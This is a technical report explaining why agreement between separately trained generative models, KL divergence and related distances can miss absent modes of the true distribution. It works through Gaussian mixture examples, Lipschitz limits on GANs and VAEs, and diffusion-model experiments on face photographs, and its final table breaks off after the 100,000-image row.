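# Missing modes: why convergence, KL divergence and sliced distances can fail to measure generalisation in generative models

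## What a generative model should learn, and two meanings of convergence

A generative model is a computer program, now nearly always a neural network, that produces new examples of data such as photographs, speech, protein structures or text. Developers train it on real examples and can then generate as many new ones as they like. We treat the real examples as independent draws from one unknown probability distribution, and a good model should draw from a distribution very close to that one. Lai, Song and colleagues define the goal of generative modelling this way in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025).

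It is hard to check whether a model has learned the true distribution, because nobody has that distribution to compare it with. Evaluators therefore rely on indirect evidence. They train two models on separate data and see whether the outputs match, estimate the model's divergence from the true distribution, or compare those two distributions one projection at a time. Depending on the setup, a model can do well on each of these tests and still never produce an entire kind of example, as when a face generator never draws a face in profile.

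### The true, the empirical and the learnt distribution

Each example is a point in a space of d dimensions. For a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels, d = 1,024, with one brightness value per pixel. The training set has n such points, and the load γ = n/d is the number of training examples per dimension.

The true distribution, P*, is the one the training data came from. The empirical distribution puts weight 1/n on each of the n training examples. The learnt distribution, P̂, is the one the trained model samples from. Developers want P̂ to be close to P*, but they only have the empirical distribution to work with.

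A program that stored the training set and returned random items from it would reproduce the empirical distribution perfectly, but it would be worthless as a generative model. Anyone with the training set could do the same without a model, and the program would leak any private or copyrighted material in the set. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, distinguish novelty, which means that samples are not copies of training data, from fidelity, which means that they match the true distribution. A model needs both, since pure noise is perfectly novel and copies have high fidelity. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, set similar requirements: the distance between P̂ and P* should be small, and no sample should be anomalously close to a training point. They cite a rule from earlier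 work that counts a sample as a copy when its nearest training example is less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

The usual distances between distributions don't detect copying, so it needs a separate test. Marion and Wu trained image models on small subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs, and tracked two such distances against both the training images and held-out images. The training and held-out values stayed almost identical throughout, even as the models went from generating new images to copying their training images. The values stay close because both sets of images come from the same distribution, so the sets are close together and a model near one is also near the other.

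### Modes and leading directions

A mode is a region of high probability separated from other such regions by regions of low probability. Among handwritten digits, the sevens might form one mode and the zeros another, because few people write anything halfway between. A missing mode is a mode of P* to which the learnt distribution gives no weight, or far too little. The individual samples can still be good, since a model can draw flawless zeros and never draw a seven.

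Covariance is a coarser description of shape. The entry in row i and column j of the d × d covariance matrix Σ measures how strongly coordinates i and j rise and fall together. Σ also gives the variance of the data along any unit vector v, which is vᵀΣv. The direction with the largest variance is called the leading direction. It is the top eigenvector of Σ, and its eigenvalue is the variance along it. The second direction has the largest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on through all d directions.

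In many data sets, a few directions have far more variance than the rest because a few hidden causes affect many coordinates at once. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) gives the examples of lighting and pose in images, and communities in a social network, which shape many people's connections. It models such a cause as a spike, which is one direction with extra variance β in data that otherwise vary equally in every direction. The remaining directions make up the bulk.

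### How a diffusion model turns noise into data

Diffusion models are among the most successful generative models for images, video and audio. To train one, we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean example x to get y = x + σz. A network then learns to predict x from y, with a squared-error loss, across a wide range of noise levels. The best possible prediction is E[x | y], the average of all the clean examples that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability given y.

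The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-density, ∇ log p(x). At each point it is an arrow in the direction in which probability rises fastest. For a standard Gaussian the score at x is simply −x, an arrow back to the centre. Denoising and the score are two forms of the same thing, by an identity that statisticians call Tweedie's formula:

∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ²

Here p_σ is the density of the noised data. The score points from a noisy sample towards its best denoised estimate, so a network that denoises well at noise level σ also gives the score at that level.

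To generate a sample, the program starts from pure noise and takes many small steps guided by the learnt score, while the noise level falls from very large to almost zero. Broad structure settles before detail. Lai and colleagues describe two versions of this procedure, one that adds a little fresh randomness at each step and one that follows a deterministic differential equation. With exact scores, both versions produce the same distribution at every noise level. In the deterministic version, the starting noise fully determines the output, so evaluators can give two models the same noise and compare their outputs.

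The training problem has an exact solution, and it is the copier. With only the training points x₁, …, xₙ to average over, the optimal denoiser is

f(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) xᵢ, with wᵢ(y) proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) describes each training point as pulling the noisy sample towards itself, with a strength that depends on the distance between them. As σ shrinks, the nearest point's weight dominates and the sample moves onto that point. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives the exact result that the sampler always returns a training example as the number of sampling steps goes to infinity.

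A diffusion model therefore generates new samples only because the trained network does not reach the optimum of its training objective. Marion and Wu sort the proposed reasons into limited network capacity, the optimiser (including stopping training early) and the architecture. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often conflate several outcomes that can occur without one another: driving the training loss to zero, copying the data, denoising fresh data well, and generating from a distribution close to P*. They prove that very wide networks in the "lazy" regime, where a network behaves like a simpler and well-understood kernel method, can drive the training loss to zero without copying. But at nearly the same point, the learnt score on fresh data decays to the score of pure noise, so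 the model denoises fresh data poorly.

### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

The most common measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. From the true to the learnt distribution it is

KL(P*‖P̂) = ∫ P*(x) log [P*(x) / P̂(x)] dx

The forward KL is the average, over examples drawn from the true distribution P*, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each example is under P* than under P̂. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The reverse KL, KL(P̂‖P*), averages log [P̂(x) / P*(x)] over the model's samples instead.

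The two directions of KL divergence generally give different values. Let P* be a one-dimensional Gaussian of variance 4 and P̂ one of variance 1, both with mean zero. The forward KL is ½(4 − 1 − log 4) ≈ 0.81 nats, and the reverse is ½(¼ − 1 + log 4) ≈ 0.32 nats. The forward KL is larger because P* often produces values that are very unlikely under P̂, whereas samples from P̂ are typical under P*. The gap is far larger when P̂ misses a mode of P*.

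Lai and colleagues also show why forward KL is the natural direction for training. It equals −E[log P̂(x)], averaged over true data, minus the entropy of P*. The entropy does not depend on the model, so minimising forward KL is the same as maximising the probability that the model gives to real data. Nobody knows the entropy of P* for photographs, so an evaluator can rank two models by forward KL without knowing how far either is from zero.

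KL can also be infinite, whenever the second distribution gives probability zero to a set of outcomes that has positive probability under the first. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) shows that KL is infinite in both directions when real data lie on a thin curved surface inside the d-dimensional space and the model spreads its probability through the full space, however good the samples look. KL is also infinite in both directions between the empirical distribution and a smooth P*, because the empirical distribution gives no probability to the space between the training points and P* gives none to any single point. A model that copies the training data perfectly therefore has infinite KL, even though it did well on Marion and Wu's distance measurements.

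A diffusion model does not report P̂(x) directly, but its score errors limit its forward KL. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, use the bound

KL(P*‖P̂) ≤ ∫₀^∞ E‖∇ log p_σ(y) − s(y)‖² σ dσ

where s is the learnt score at noise level σ, and the average runs over noisy versions of true data. A model with the right score at every noise level has the right distribution.

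### Model bias and model variance

Suppose a developer collected many training sets of the same size and trained a new model on each. Model variance is how much the learnt distribution changes from one training set to the next. Model bias is how far the learnt distribution stays from P* even with unlimited data, because the network and its training procedure favour a different distribution. Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out that one can estimate variance without knowing P*, by training more models, but measuring bias requires P*, which is unknown for photographs.

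Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, write the split as an equation. Fix a noisy point, and average over the models that might have generated it:

average of ‖s_model − s*‖² = ‖s̄ − s*‖² + average of ‖s_model − s̄‖²

Here s* is the true score, and s̄ is the score of the distribution obtained by pooling all the models' samples. The term ‖s̄ − s*‖² is the bias, the error that the models share. The last term is the variance, their scatter around the pooled score. This bias is slightly broader than the one defined above because the training sets have a fixed size, so it also includes shared errors that more data would remove.

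Both groups tie the word "generalisation" to variance. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define it as near-zero model variance and state that the definition is agnostic to bias. Pai and colleagues define it as a very weak dependence of the trained model on its particular training set, with memorisation as the opposite extreme. Under either definition, a useless program that ignores its data and always returns Gaussian noise generalises perfectly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues look to the visual quality of the samples for a sign that bias is low, and they add that good-looking images do not guarantee it. A missing mode is a clear case, since every image the model does produce may be excellent. (Garnier-Brun and colleagues use "bias" for something else, an excessive closeness of samples to the training data.)

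### Two things called convergence

Researchers use "convergence" with two meanings. Kadkhodaie and colleagues mean that two models trained on separate data give nearly the same output from the same noise, as their face generators did once the training sets were large enough. Maillard and Goldt follow this usage and call their measure of it the convergence overlap. This measure compares two learnt distributions with each other, not with P*. Statisticians normally mean that some distance between P̂ and P* shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Marion and Wu list several papers that prove how fast this happens for diffusion models, but they doubt that such proofs explain practice, since most assume a network that minimises its training loss almost exactly.

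Even a single paper can use both senses. Pai and colleagues first describe models that converge to the same learnt distribution as their data sets grow, and soon afterwards an output distribution that converges to the true one. Both descriptions are correct for a sufficiently powerful model with unlimited data, which may be why the ambiguity persists. With finite data or a limited network, models can agree with each other without matching the true distribution. This report therefore uses "agreement between models" for the match between separately trained models, and always names the distance when it describes convergence to the truth.

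Models that are close to the true distribution P* also agree with each other in some sense. For example, if two models are each within 0.01 of P* in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event), they are within 0.02 of each other. But models that agree with each other need not be close to P*. Maillard and Goldt note that two models can capture the same subset of modes and produce very similar samples while their KL divergence to the truth stays large. Such models have low variance but share a large bias.

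The choice of distance matters too. A model that drops a mode of weight 1% and gets everything else right is only about 0.01 from the truth in total variation, which most evaluators would welcome. Other distances, including sliced distances, which compare one-dimensional projections of the data, measure the same loss differently. The measure and the data determine what we can infer about the modes of P* from agreement between models or from a small distance to P*. Two artificial distributions, simple enough to work out by hand, show this dependence.

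### Two running examples

Both examples have d = 1000, roughly the dimension of the small greyscale picture above, and single out one direction, given by a vector u of length one.

Example A is a mixture of two Gaussian clouds with unit variance in every direction. One is centred at +5u with weight 1 − ε, and the other at −5u with weight ε. Unless stated otherwise ε = 0.5, so the clouds are equally common, and a smaller ε makes the cloud at −5u a rare mode. The clouds are clearly separated along u, where with equal weights the density at either centre is more than 130,000 times the density halfway between them. The separation is much harder to see in the full space, because two points from the same cloud are typically √2000 ≈ 44.7 apart, two points from opposite clouds are typically √2100 ≈ 45.8 apart, and chance alone moves such distances by about 1.

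Example A also shows at what noise level the modes appear during denoising. Noise of standard deviation σ widens each cloud to variance 1 + σ². With equal weights, the two humps along u merge into a single peak once that variance reaches 25, at σ ≈ 4.9. As the sampler reduces the noise below this level, the samples have to divide between the two clouds.

Example B is a single Gaussian, with no separate modes. It has mean zero and covariance I + βuuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Its variance is 1 + β along u and 1 in each of the 999 directions at right angles to u. Maillard and Goldt analyse this spiked model, in which u is the main latent factor of the data and β is its strength.

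The two examples have the same covariance when the mixture has equal weights and β = a². With centres at ±a along u, the mixture's coordinate along u is +a or −a plus unit noise, so it has mean zero and variance 1 + a². All other directions have variance 1. Centres at ±5 therefore correspond to β = 25, and Maillard and Goldt mention the case a = 1. If the weights are ε and 1 − ε, the extra variance along u is 4ε(1 − ε)a². For a = 5, this falls from 25 at equal weights to 9 at ε = 0.1 and about 1 at ε = 0.01, so a rare mode has only a small effect on the covariance.

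A test that uses only means and covariances therefore cannot distinguish Example A with equal weights from Example B with β = 25. Yet about 30% of the draws from Example B lie within 2 units of the origin along u, where Example A has its gap, compared with roughly 0.1% of the draws from Example A. Real training methods can also lose this gap. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that when n grows in proportion to d, their lazily trained diffusion models generate an asymptotically Gaussian distribution, whatever the shape of the data. Trained on Example A, such a model could at best generate something like Example B, one long cloud with no gap in the middle.

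## How a model can fit its training data and still lack modes

A model with a low training loss may still lack modes of the true distribution. The loss does not measure the absence of a mode that is missing from the training set. The model can also miss a mode that is in the training set, either because the generator is too smooth to keep its samples in separate clusters or because training works poorly when clusters are far apart. More data helps if the training set lacks the mode but may do little if the generator is too smooth, so an evaluator who finds a mode missing needs to know the cause.

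### The mode never entered the training set

Suppose a mode has weight ε in P*, so each independent draw lands in it with probability ε. All n draws miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nε) when ε is small. In Example A, with a rare cloud of weight 0.001 and n = 1,000 training points, the probability that no point comes from the rare cloud is 0.37, so more than a third of such training sets would look like a single Gaussian. At weight 0.01, the probability is about 0.00004.

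When a distribution has many rare modes, a training set will almost certainly miss some of them. Suppose 1,000 rare modes have probability 0.0001 each, 10% in total, and a few common modes hold the rest. A training set of n = 1,000 misses any particular rare mode with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, so about 905 of the 1,000 are absent. If another developer collects a separate set of the same size, both sets miss a particular rare mode with probability 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.819, so about 819 rare modes are absent from both sets and only about 9 appear in both.

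The 905 modes absent from one training set hold about 9% of the true distribution P*. A model that learnt every mode in its data perfectly would still never produce examples from these absent modes. With n training examples, the expected number of absent modes is 1,000 × e^(−n/10,000), which falls below one at about 69,000 examples.

Nobody can count modes that they have never seen, but an evaluator can estimate their total weight from the training set alone. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

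unseen weight ≈ N₁ / n

where N₁ is the number of modes with exactly one example in the sample. In the case above, the expected N₁ is 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 90.5. The estimate is therefore about 0.09, which matches the true unseen weight, and chance moves it by about 0.01 from one sample to the next.

This works because each example can be treated as a new draw after the other n − 1. It comes from an unseen mode exactly when no other example shares its mode. The fraction of examples for which this holds is N₁/n, so the expected value of N₁/n equals the expected unseen weight after n − 1 draws.

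The estimate gives the total weight of the missing modes, not their number, so 9% could mean 905 modes or a million smaller ones. It also depends on how the evaluator sorts the examples into modes beforehand. Every photograph is unique, so the estimate is 100% if each one counts as its own mode, but zero if all faces count as one mode. Duplicates also violate the method's assumption of independent draws. If every image in a scraped collection appeared twice, N₁ would be zero however many modes the collection lacked.

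An evaluator can recognise this cause by checking whether the mode is missing from the training set. Another sign is that some fresh examples from the same source will resemble nothing in the training set. In the case above, this would be true of about 90 of every 1,000 fresh draws.

A mode can also have too few distinct training examples for the model to learn its shape. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed a denoiser with a single hidden layer. They assumed that the training data fall into tight clusters whose means are more than 90 degrees apart, which is possible for at most d + 1 clusters in d dimensions. Under this assumption, the training loss has a local minimum at which each cluster has its own block of hidden units. If a cluster has many distinct examples, its block encodes the cluster's mean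 and main directions of variance, so the denoiser can produce new members of the cluster. If a cluster is one example repeated, a single hidden unit stores that example.

In their experiments, a network trained on five face photographs stored the photographs in its weights, while one trained on 10,000 learnt general statistics of faces. A model may therefore represent a rare mode only as a copy of a training example. Zhang and colleagues detect such copies from the network's activations, because memorised samples strongly activate a few hidden units, while new samples activate many units moderately. On 1,000 samples from the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, their method, which measures the spread of the activations, identified 96% of the memorised samples at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

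### A smooth generator cannot keep modes apart

Some generative models produce a sample in one pass by drawing a vector z from a standard Gaussian and outputting g(z), where g is a network. Two examples are the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which g trains against another network trained to distinguish its outputs from real data, and the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which g is trained to reconstruct data from compressed codes. The Lipschitz constant L of g is the largest factor by which g can stretch distances, so ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all inputs z and z′.

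Salmona, Delon and colleagues (2022) proved in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that the Lipschitz constant L of a generator g limits how cleanly g can separate modes. The Gaussian input distribution has no gaps, so if g sends some inputs to one mode and some to another, it must send a strip of inputs between them to the space between the modes. That strip is at least as wide as the gap between the modes divided by L.

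In Example A, let the gap be the region within 2 units of the origin along u, which is 4 units wide. For a generator with L = 10, the strip of inputs mapped into the gap is at least 0.4 wide. If the generator gives the two clouds equal shares, the strip sits in the middle of the Gaussian, where the inputs are densest, and about 16% of the samples fall in the gap. P* puts only 0.1% there. Moving the strip into the tail, from 2.0 to 2.4, reduces the share of samples in the gap to 1.5%, but then 97.7% of the samples go to one cloud and 0.8% to the other. So a generator with L = 10 either puts many samples in the gap or nearly drops a mode.

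Salmona and colleagues also give a condition for an exact fit. For two clouds with centres m₁ and m₂, standard deviation σ and weights λ and 1 − λ, the generator needs

L ≥ σ exp( ‖m₂ − m₁‖² / 8σ² − Φ⁻¹(λ)² / 2 )

where Φ⁻¹(λ) is the point below which a standard Gaussian has probability λ. For Example A with equal weights this is e^12.5, or about 268,000. With a rare cloud of weight 0.01 it is about 18,000, so the bound is weaker for unbalanced modes.

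There is a lower bound on the total variation distance between P* and a generator that misses the exact fit. In Example A, this bound is Φ(2.5/L) − 0.5 − 0.003, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and 0.003 is the true probability of a region next to the midpoint.

| Lipschitz constant L | Smallest share of samples in the gap, with equal shares for the clouds | Lower bound on total variation |
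|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.007 |

The bound on total variation is loose, because it reaches zero at L ≈ 320 while an exact fit needs L = 268,000. Salmona and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the bound does not count the samples that the modes lose when samples fall in the gap between them.

Their bound on the reverse KL, KL(P̂‖P*), grows without limit as the true distribution's probability in the gap approaches zero. In Example A, with L = 10 and equal shares, the bound gives a KL of at least 0.61 nats. For the generator that sends 97.7% of its samples to one cloud, it gives only 0.02 nats, because few samples fall in the gap. The bound therefore detects filled gaps much better than dropped modes.

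Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model of similar size on 50,000 draws from two equal one-dimensional Gaussians. With the centres at ±10, the VAE produced both modes but also many samples between them, while the GAN left the gap empty and lost parts of the distribution. An exact fit would need a Lipschitz constant L ≥ e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, which no trained network approaches. The VAE and the GAN both put about as few samples between the modes as their Lipschitz constants allowed. The diffusion model neither filled the gap nor lost parts of the distribution.

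Developers often limit L to stabilise training. When Salmona and colleagues applied spectral normalisation, a common technique that caps L at about 1, the GAN concentrated on one mode. They then used a penalty to steer L towards 5, 15 and 25. At the higher values the GAN began to produce both modes, but training also became more prone to collapse.

It is unclear how much this matters for photographs. Salmona and colleagues note that GANs and VAEs do well on face photographs, and suggest that such data may have no well-separated modes. They consider it an open problem whether natural images have such modes. All the models they tested did better on real handwritten 3s and 7s than on an artificial mixture of two noisy images. They suggest that the real digits are less separated.

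Later papers extend the limit to other settings:

- *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) derives a similar limit for robot controllers that learn by imitating demonstrations. If the modes are well separated, a generator with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give substantial probability to many of them at once.
- *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (2026) replaces the single constant L with the generator's local slopes, so its analysis also covers networks that are steep in only a few places.
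- *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) makes the argument for flow models, which carry noise to data along smooth, invertible paths. Such a map cannot cut one connected region into two, so it leaves thin bridges of samples between modes, and in scientific data these samples may be physically impossible.

Diffusion models escape the limit in practice because they apply the network many times, and the small stretches from each step of the deterministic sampler multiply. The limit still holds for the whole map from starting noise to output, so it matters again when developers cut the number of steps to save computing time. *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (2026) shows that if the velocity field that moves the samples has Lipschitz constant K, a sampler with N steps can stretch distances by a factor of at most (1 + K/N)^N, which rises towards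 e^K as N grows. With K = 12.5, a sampler with very many steps can just reach the factor of 268,000 that Example A needs. Four steps reach at most 290, two steps 53 and one step 13.5. A one-step generator with a maximum stretch of 13.5 that gave the two clouds equal shares would put at least 12% of its samples in the gap. It would need a much steeper network to put fewer there.

An overly smooth generator typically produces samples that belong to no mode, such as a digit halfway between a 3 and a 7. It may instead drop a mode that has plenty of examples in the training set. An evaluator can also test for excess smoothness by moving in small steps between two inputs that produce samples from different modes. If the outputs pass gradually through implausible examples, the generator is too smooth to jump from one mode to the other.

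### Training can lose distant modes

Even a diffusion model with many sampling steps can fail when the modes lie far apart. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Properties of Diffusion Models*, studied this with a theorem and a set of small experiments. The theorem concerns a one-dimensional mixture with unit-variance modes at −μ and +μ, and a network with m hidden units in which only the output weights train. After training for a time τ on n examples,

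KL(P*‖P̂) ≲ poly(μ) × [τ⁴/(mn) + τ³/m²] + 1/τ + other terms

where ≲ hides constants, poly(μ) is a polynomial in μ, and the other terms cover the network's limited width and the starting noise. The 1/τ term shrinks as training proceeds. The terms in brackets grow, because the network increasingly fits its particular sample, so there is a best time to stop. For data in a bounded region the factor poly(μ) disappears, and stopping at the best time gives an error of order n^(−2/5) when m grows in proportion to n. With distant modes the bracketed terms take over earlier, so training has to stop sooner and the remaining error is larger.

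This is only an upper bound, so a large value does not prove that the error is large. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and also base their claim on experiments. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,000 draws from a two-mode mixture, once with the modes 6 apart and once with the modes 30 apart, with everything else the same.

With the modes 6 apart, the forward KL fell until about epoch 800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then rose and began to oscillate. The learnt density gradually fitted both modes between epochs 100 and 1,000, but had drifted away from them by epoch 1,900. With the modes 30 apart, the fit was best at epoch 100 but still poor, and at epochs 1,000 and 1,900 the model had almost always collapsed to a single mode. Li and colleagues plotted the KL curve only for the distance of 6, so the evidence for the collapse is the learnt densities at three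 epochs. A rerun with Adam, a different optimiser, gave the same pattern.

They explain the collapse by a mismatch between the network and the score. For two equally weighted modes at ±μ, the true score of the clean data is −x + μ tanh(μx). Away from the middle, this is nearly a straight line with slope −1 and an intercept of +μ or −μ. In their simplified network, the same parameters set both the slope and the intercept, so the two tend to have similar sizes. For modes 30 apart, the target needs a slope of size 1 and an intercept of size 15. The score also has to switch from one line to the other in the middle, where its slope is μ² − 1, which is 8 for modes 6 apart and 224 for modes 30 apart.

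Rescaling the data doesn't remove the difficulty. Dividing by the standard deviation moves the distant modes close to −1 and +1, but it also shrinks each one to a width of about 0.07, so the gap between them is as large as before relative to their width.

Li and colleagues also tested real images. They grouped MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into clusters, and trained one diffusion model on the two clusters farthest apart and another on the two closest together. The model trained on the distant clusters had a higher training loss and produced worse samples. This evidence is weaker because the lowest achievable loss differs between data sets, and distant clusters may be harder to denoise for reasons unrelated to the gap.

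A small, generic network can collapse, as in the one-dimensional example, but *Analysis of Learning a Flow-based Generative Model from Limited Sample Complexity* (Cui, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) shows that a well-chosen network avoids this. The paper studies two equal clouds in very high dimension, with centres 2√d apart (about 63 units for d = 1000). Its denoiser is a multiple of the input plus one hidden unit with an activation such as tanh, which closely matches the form of the true denoiser for two opposite clouds. The paper proves that the squared distance between the generated and true centres shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of training samples, and that no method can achieve a better rate.

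The network's design explains part of this success. With an odd activation such as tanh, the denoiser treats x and −x as mirror images, so the model must give the two clouds equal weight and cannot drop one. A developer who does not know the modes in advance cannot build them into the network this way. For mixtures more generally, *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) reports that trained diffusion models can get the weights right even though the score barely depends on them. In Salmona and colleagues' tests on noisy digit images, however, the diffusion model separated the two modes but got their proportions wrong, and a larger network reduced the error.

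When this is the cause, a mode that is common in the training set fades or changes weight during training, while samples within the remaining modes still look right. An evaluator with checkpoints from several epochs can compare the share of samples in each mode. If the shares keep changing long after the samples look good, the final model alone is poor evidence about the mode weights.

### When an inaccurate score still covers the data

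*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) proves that a coarse score can be enough to avoid losing parts of the distribution when the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension k, much lower than d. In the paper, a distribution covers the data at scale δ if it gives every patch of radius δ on the surface at least c times the patch's true probability, where c is a constant that does not depend on n.

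The reason is that, close to the surface, the score mostly describes the surface's shape. At noise variance t, the true score at a point x near the surface is

−(x − π(x)) / t + terms that stay bounded as t shrinks

where π(x) is the nearest point on the surface. How the probability varies along the surface affects only the bounded terms. The first term grows as 1/t, so a network whose errors grow more slowly still points towards the surface. The sampler then does roughly the following: it takes true data blurred with a moderate amount of noise, and moves each blurred point to the nearest point on the surface. The blurring spreads probability into the spaces between training examples, and the projection puts it back where real data can occur.

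The n training examples leave holes of size about n^(−1/k) on the k-dimensional surface. Shen and colleagues prove that the model covers the surface at scale n^(−β/(4k)), where β measures the surface's smoothness (how many times it can be differentiated). With k = 10, β = 8 and a million examples, the holes shrink from about 0.25 in the training data to about 0.06 in the model, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The model's holes are smaller than the data's only when β is above 4.

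The model also approaches its blurred-and-projected target quickly. If the score is accurate at high noise, halving the distance to this target takes about four times as much data. The error in estimating the full distribution shrinks as n^(−1/k), so halving it takes about a thousand times as much data when k = 10.

The assumptions decide whether this helps with missing modes:

- The surface must be one connected piece, bounded and without edges, and must not bend too sharply or come too close to itself. Two modes on separate pieces therefore fall outside the theorem. So does Example A, whose clouds fill the whole space.
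- The density on the surface must stay between two positive limits. A single surface can have two peaks with a thin region between them, so the theorem does admit modes in the sense of this report, as long as the region between them is not empty. However, the constant c depends on those limits, and it may be very small when the density varies a great deal.
- The score must be accurate at moderate and high noise. Only the last, low-noise stage can be coarse, and there the network must belong to a special class whose scores act like projections onto a smooth surface.

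The theorem does not contradict the collapse that Li and colleagues observed, because it assumes that the model is accurate at high noise levels. These include σ ≈ 15, where samples divide between modes 30 apart, by the same reasoning as for Example A. The theorem also assumes enough data for the training set to reach every part of the surface, which excludes cases where the training set contains no examples from a mode.

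Covering every mode is a weaker property than giving each mode the right weight. If c were 0.01, a model could cut a mode's weight from 50% to 0.5% and still satisfy the definition of coverage. Shen and colleagues note that their condition on the low-noise score cannot by itself guarantee the right distribution, since two very different distributions with the same support can both satisfy it. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) studies data whose modes lie near different low-dimensional structures. It argues that theories that assume a single surface cannot explain why diffusion models do well on such data, and concludes that diffusion models can learn these distributions at the best possible statistical rate.

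## Training two models on separate data and comparing their samples

If two face generators that share no training images turn the same noise into the same face, that face is unlikely to be a copy from either training set. The comparison measures model variance, so it cannot detect errors that both models make.

### The procedure

An evaluator with one data set runs the test in five steps.

1. Remove near-duplicates. If the same photograph is in both halves, both models may copy it and appear to agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues dropped images whose cosine similarity to another image was above 0.95. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated.
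2. Split the remaining images at random into two sets with no image in common.
3. Train one model on each set, with the same architecture and settings. Repeat with smaller and larger sets to see how the result depends on n.
4. Draw several thousand starting noises and run both models from each one with a deterministic sampler.
5. For each noise, measure how similar the two outputs are, and how similar each output is to its closest training image.

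Two models that copy their training images give different outputs from the same noise, and each output closely matches an image in that model's own training set. Models that agree without copying give nearly the same output, which is no closer to one training set than to the other. Comparing each output with the other model's training set is a useful control, since any new face looks somewhat like some face in a large collection. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) uses this control.

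An evaluator can also compare the two denoisers directly, without sampling. Garnier-Brun and colleagues add noise to real images, give the same noisy image to both networks and compare their predictions at each noise level. This shows at which stage of generation the models differ.

### All the noise has to match

The fourth step requires a deterministic sampler because noise added during sampling can change the output completely. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) took two face models that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had trained on separate data and ran a 250-step sampler that adds noise at every step, controlling every random draw. The average cosine similarity of the two models' outputs was 0.91 when both received the same added noise and 0.02 when the added noise differed. The starting noise had little effect. With the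 same added noise, the similarity was 0.93 from the same starting noise and 0.89 from different starting noise.

If a sampler adds noise as it runs, an evaluator who fixes only the starting noise could conclude that two nearly identical models have nothing in common. The evaluator can avoid this by using the same full noise sequence for both models, or by choosing a sampler that adds no noise after the start.

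In a smaller experiment, Emmerling and colleagues trained two models for 50 epochs on 500 butterfly pictures each. Given the same noise, these models also produced very similar images, whereas Kadkhodaie and colleagues had found agreement only with far larger training sets. Fifty epochs on 500 pictures is very little training, and Emmerling and colleagues observed that the networks could barely denoise at high noise levels. The two models may therefore agree because neither has learnt much from its own data, as in the extreme case of the program that ignores its data and always returns Gaussian noise.

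### Why the test does not transfer to GANs and VAEs

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, ran the comparison on GANs and VAEs as well as diffusion models. They found that separately trained GANs and VAEs gave unrelated outputs from the same input vector, and concluded that these models do not capture the underlying distribution well. They linked this to GANs' tendency to drop modes.

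When two GANs or VAEs produce different samples from the same input z, this is not evidence of a missing mode, because nothing in their training determines which z should give which sample g(z). If the true distribution is a standard Gaussian, for example, the generators g(z) = z and g(z) = −z both reproduce it perfectly, yet their outputs from the same z always have cosine similarity −1. Rotating the input also changes the individual outputs without changing their distribution, as Wang and colleagues explain.

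Diffusion models don't have this freedom. The data distribution determines the score at every noise level, and the score determines where the deterministic sampler takes each starting noise, so two diffusion models with exact scores must give the same output from the same noise. In principle, one could align two GANs before comparing them by using the directions in which each generator stretches its input most as shared axes. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such axes had fairly consistent meanings across several face GANs, such as which way the face points. They leave a full comparison to future work.

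### From copying to agreement on face photographs

Kadkhodaie and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with the images reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. After removing near-duplicates, they trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping subsets of 1 to 100,000 images. Each denoiser had 7.6 million parameters.

| Images in each subset | What the two models produced from the same noise |
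|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of training images, different for each model |
| 1,000 | Images similar to a training example, with distorted regions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical new faces, unlike any training image |

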